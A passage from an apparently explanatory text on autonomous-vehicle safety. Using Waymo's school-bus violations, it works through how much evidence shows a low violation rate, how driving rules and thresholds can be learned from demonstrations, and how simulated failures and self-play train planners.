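| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good repair can fail such a trial. A car with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters has about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 encounters, so a regulator who required zero violations would often reject it unnecessarily.

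In a January 2026 statement quoted by CBS News, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000 a week, one week without a violation would be enough to show a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000. But that is a poor standard for a fleet this size, because it allows three violations a week, twice the rate that had caused alarm in Austin. Limiting the fleet to one violation in a 36-week school year would require a rate of about 1 in 108,000. Showing that would take about 324,000 encounters without a violation, or three school years.

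The statement also doesn't define an encounter. Meeting a bus that is moving with traffic doesn't test whether a vehicle stops for a school bus when it must. In its information request, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is much closer to the right denominator for a failure rate.

Stopped buses also vary in difficulty. If one encounter in a hundred resembles the Atlanta case, with the car arriving from a side street, then 3,000 encounters include about 30 like it. If the car commits no violations in those 30, a developer can conclude only that its violation rate in such encounters is below about 10%. A developer who knows which situations caused trouble can stage more of them, as Waymo and the district did in the car park, although four hours with seven buses cannot have produced thousands of trials.

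The Austin figures are too small to show clearly whether Waymo's cars improved. Between 20 November and mid-January, the count of violations rose from 19 to 24. If three of those eight weeks were holidays, that is five violations in five school weeks, compared with the seven or eight expected from the earlier average. Even without any improvement, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Waymo's claim at the time to have seen "material improvement" may well have been true, but it would have to rest on the company's internal data.

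The clean record since March could be stronger evidence. Twenty school weeks at 3,000 stopped buses a week would be 60,000 encounters, enough to put the citation rate below 1 in 20,000. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and the police follow it up. If only one violation in ten led to a citation, the same record would put the violation rate below 1 in 2,000. Each new release also weakens the evidence from earlier ones, because a change to an apparently unrelated part of the software can alter behaviour at buses, as happened with the August 2025 release.

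Comparing Waymos with human drivers also requires knowing how often each group meets stopped school buses. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in Austin, so the 24 by Waymos by mid-January are well under 1% of the total. If Waymos made up an even smaller share of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they were worse than average.

### Learning thresholds from data

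So far people have found the faults and chosen the repairs. Researchers have also looked for ways to learn the rules themselves from driving data. The most cautious way is to learn only the numbers in the rules. In their 2019 paper on rulebooks, Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that a car can adapt to the local driving culture.

A simple way to set the minimum gap for passing parked cars is to record the gaps that drivers leave and choose a value that most of them respect. Suppose ten drivers left gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. Nine of them meet a threshold of 0.7 metres. In a city where drivers leave more room, the same procedure gives a larger threshold, and no engineer has to edit the rule.

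Censi and colleagues keep the safety rules fixed and at the top of the priority order, and argue that the car can then adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". This follows from the priority order, because the car will not accept a worse result on the collision rule to achieve any clearance learned from the data.

The claim is right about the ranking, but it is weaker than it seems. If most drivers in the data passed at 5 centimetres, the car would learn to do the same wherever it predicted no collision. The clearance was there partly to protect people when that prediction is wrong, for example because a door opens. Developers should therefore also set a minimum clearance, such as half a metre, and let the car learn only values above it.

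### Inferring whole rules from demonstrations

A more ambitious approach infers the rule as well as its numbers. In 2019, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a method for inferring constraints. It begins with a model of what drivers would do if nothing were forbidden, then looks for actions that are likely under the model but that the demonstrators never take. Suppose the model predicts that a driver in a hurry would pass a stopped school bus 80% of the time. If ten recorded drivers all wait, the chance of that without a constraint is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A constraint against passing leaves waiting as the only option and raises the chance to 1, so the method adds it.

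If one of the ten drivers passes the bus, however, the recordings are impossible under a strict constraint, so the method has to reject the constraint or treat that driver as an exception. School buses are a bad subject for this kind of learning because many drivers pass them illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before the Waymo moved. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million such violations a year in the United States. A program trained only on these drivers might treat stopping as optional, although the law clearly requires it.

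Other methods search for a temporal-logic formula. They may start from a template with a blank, such as

G(stop arm out ⇒ distance to bus ≥ *d*)

and find the largest *d* that the demonstrations satisfy. If drivers stopped 6, 7, 9 and 12 metres away, *d* is 6. More general versions also choose the predicates and the operators, looking for a formula that is true of lawful drives and false of unlawful ones. Several formulas may fit the data equally well. If every stopped school bus in the recordings is yellow, "stop for flashing red lights on a bus" and "stop for large stationary yellow vehicles" are indistinguishable, and the car might wait behind a parked yellow lorry. A person who reads the two formulas can pick the right one, which is the main advantage of learning a formula instead of adjusting a network's parameters.

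### Training on generated failures

Recordings contain few serious mistakes, so developers also produce them in simulation. A search program changes a scene, for example by moving a school bus, delaying a child or hiding the bus's stop arm behind a van, until the planner breaks a rule. The program uses the written rules to recognise violations. Developers add the scenes it finds to the training set, retrain the planner and search again.

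Self-play generates failures without a separate search program, because copies of one planner drive all the cars and get in each other's way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), describes the training of GIGAFLOW, the learned planner that came close to Mosaic's score on nuPlan. It trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. In later simulated tests, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

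This is strong evidence that a planner can learn from its own mistakes when it can make enormous numbers of them harmlessly. But the figure applies only to the simulated world and the kinds of incident its designers chose to count. A planner trained in a simulator without school buses would not learn to stop for one, and a simulator in which remote assistants always answered correctly would not have exposed the failure of 12 January.

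A guarantee still holds after retraining only if it doesn't depend on the retrained component. A fixed check on following distance remains valid after the planner is retrained, provided its assumptions about braking and measurement hold. The same is true of a rule that the car must stay stopped while a bus has its stop arm out, if that rule overrides everything the car learns. Such a rule would have kept the cars stationary in the autumn of 2025, whatever the new predictions implied about blocking the bus. It would not have helped on 12 January if the software had accepted the assistant's "No" as proof that the signals were off.
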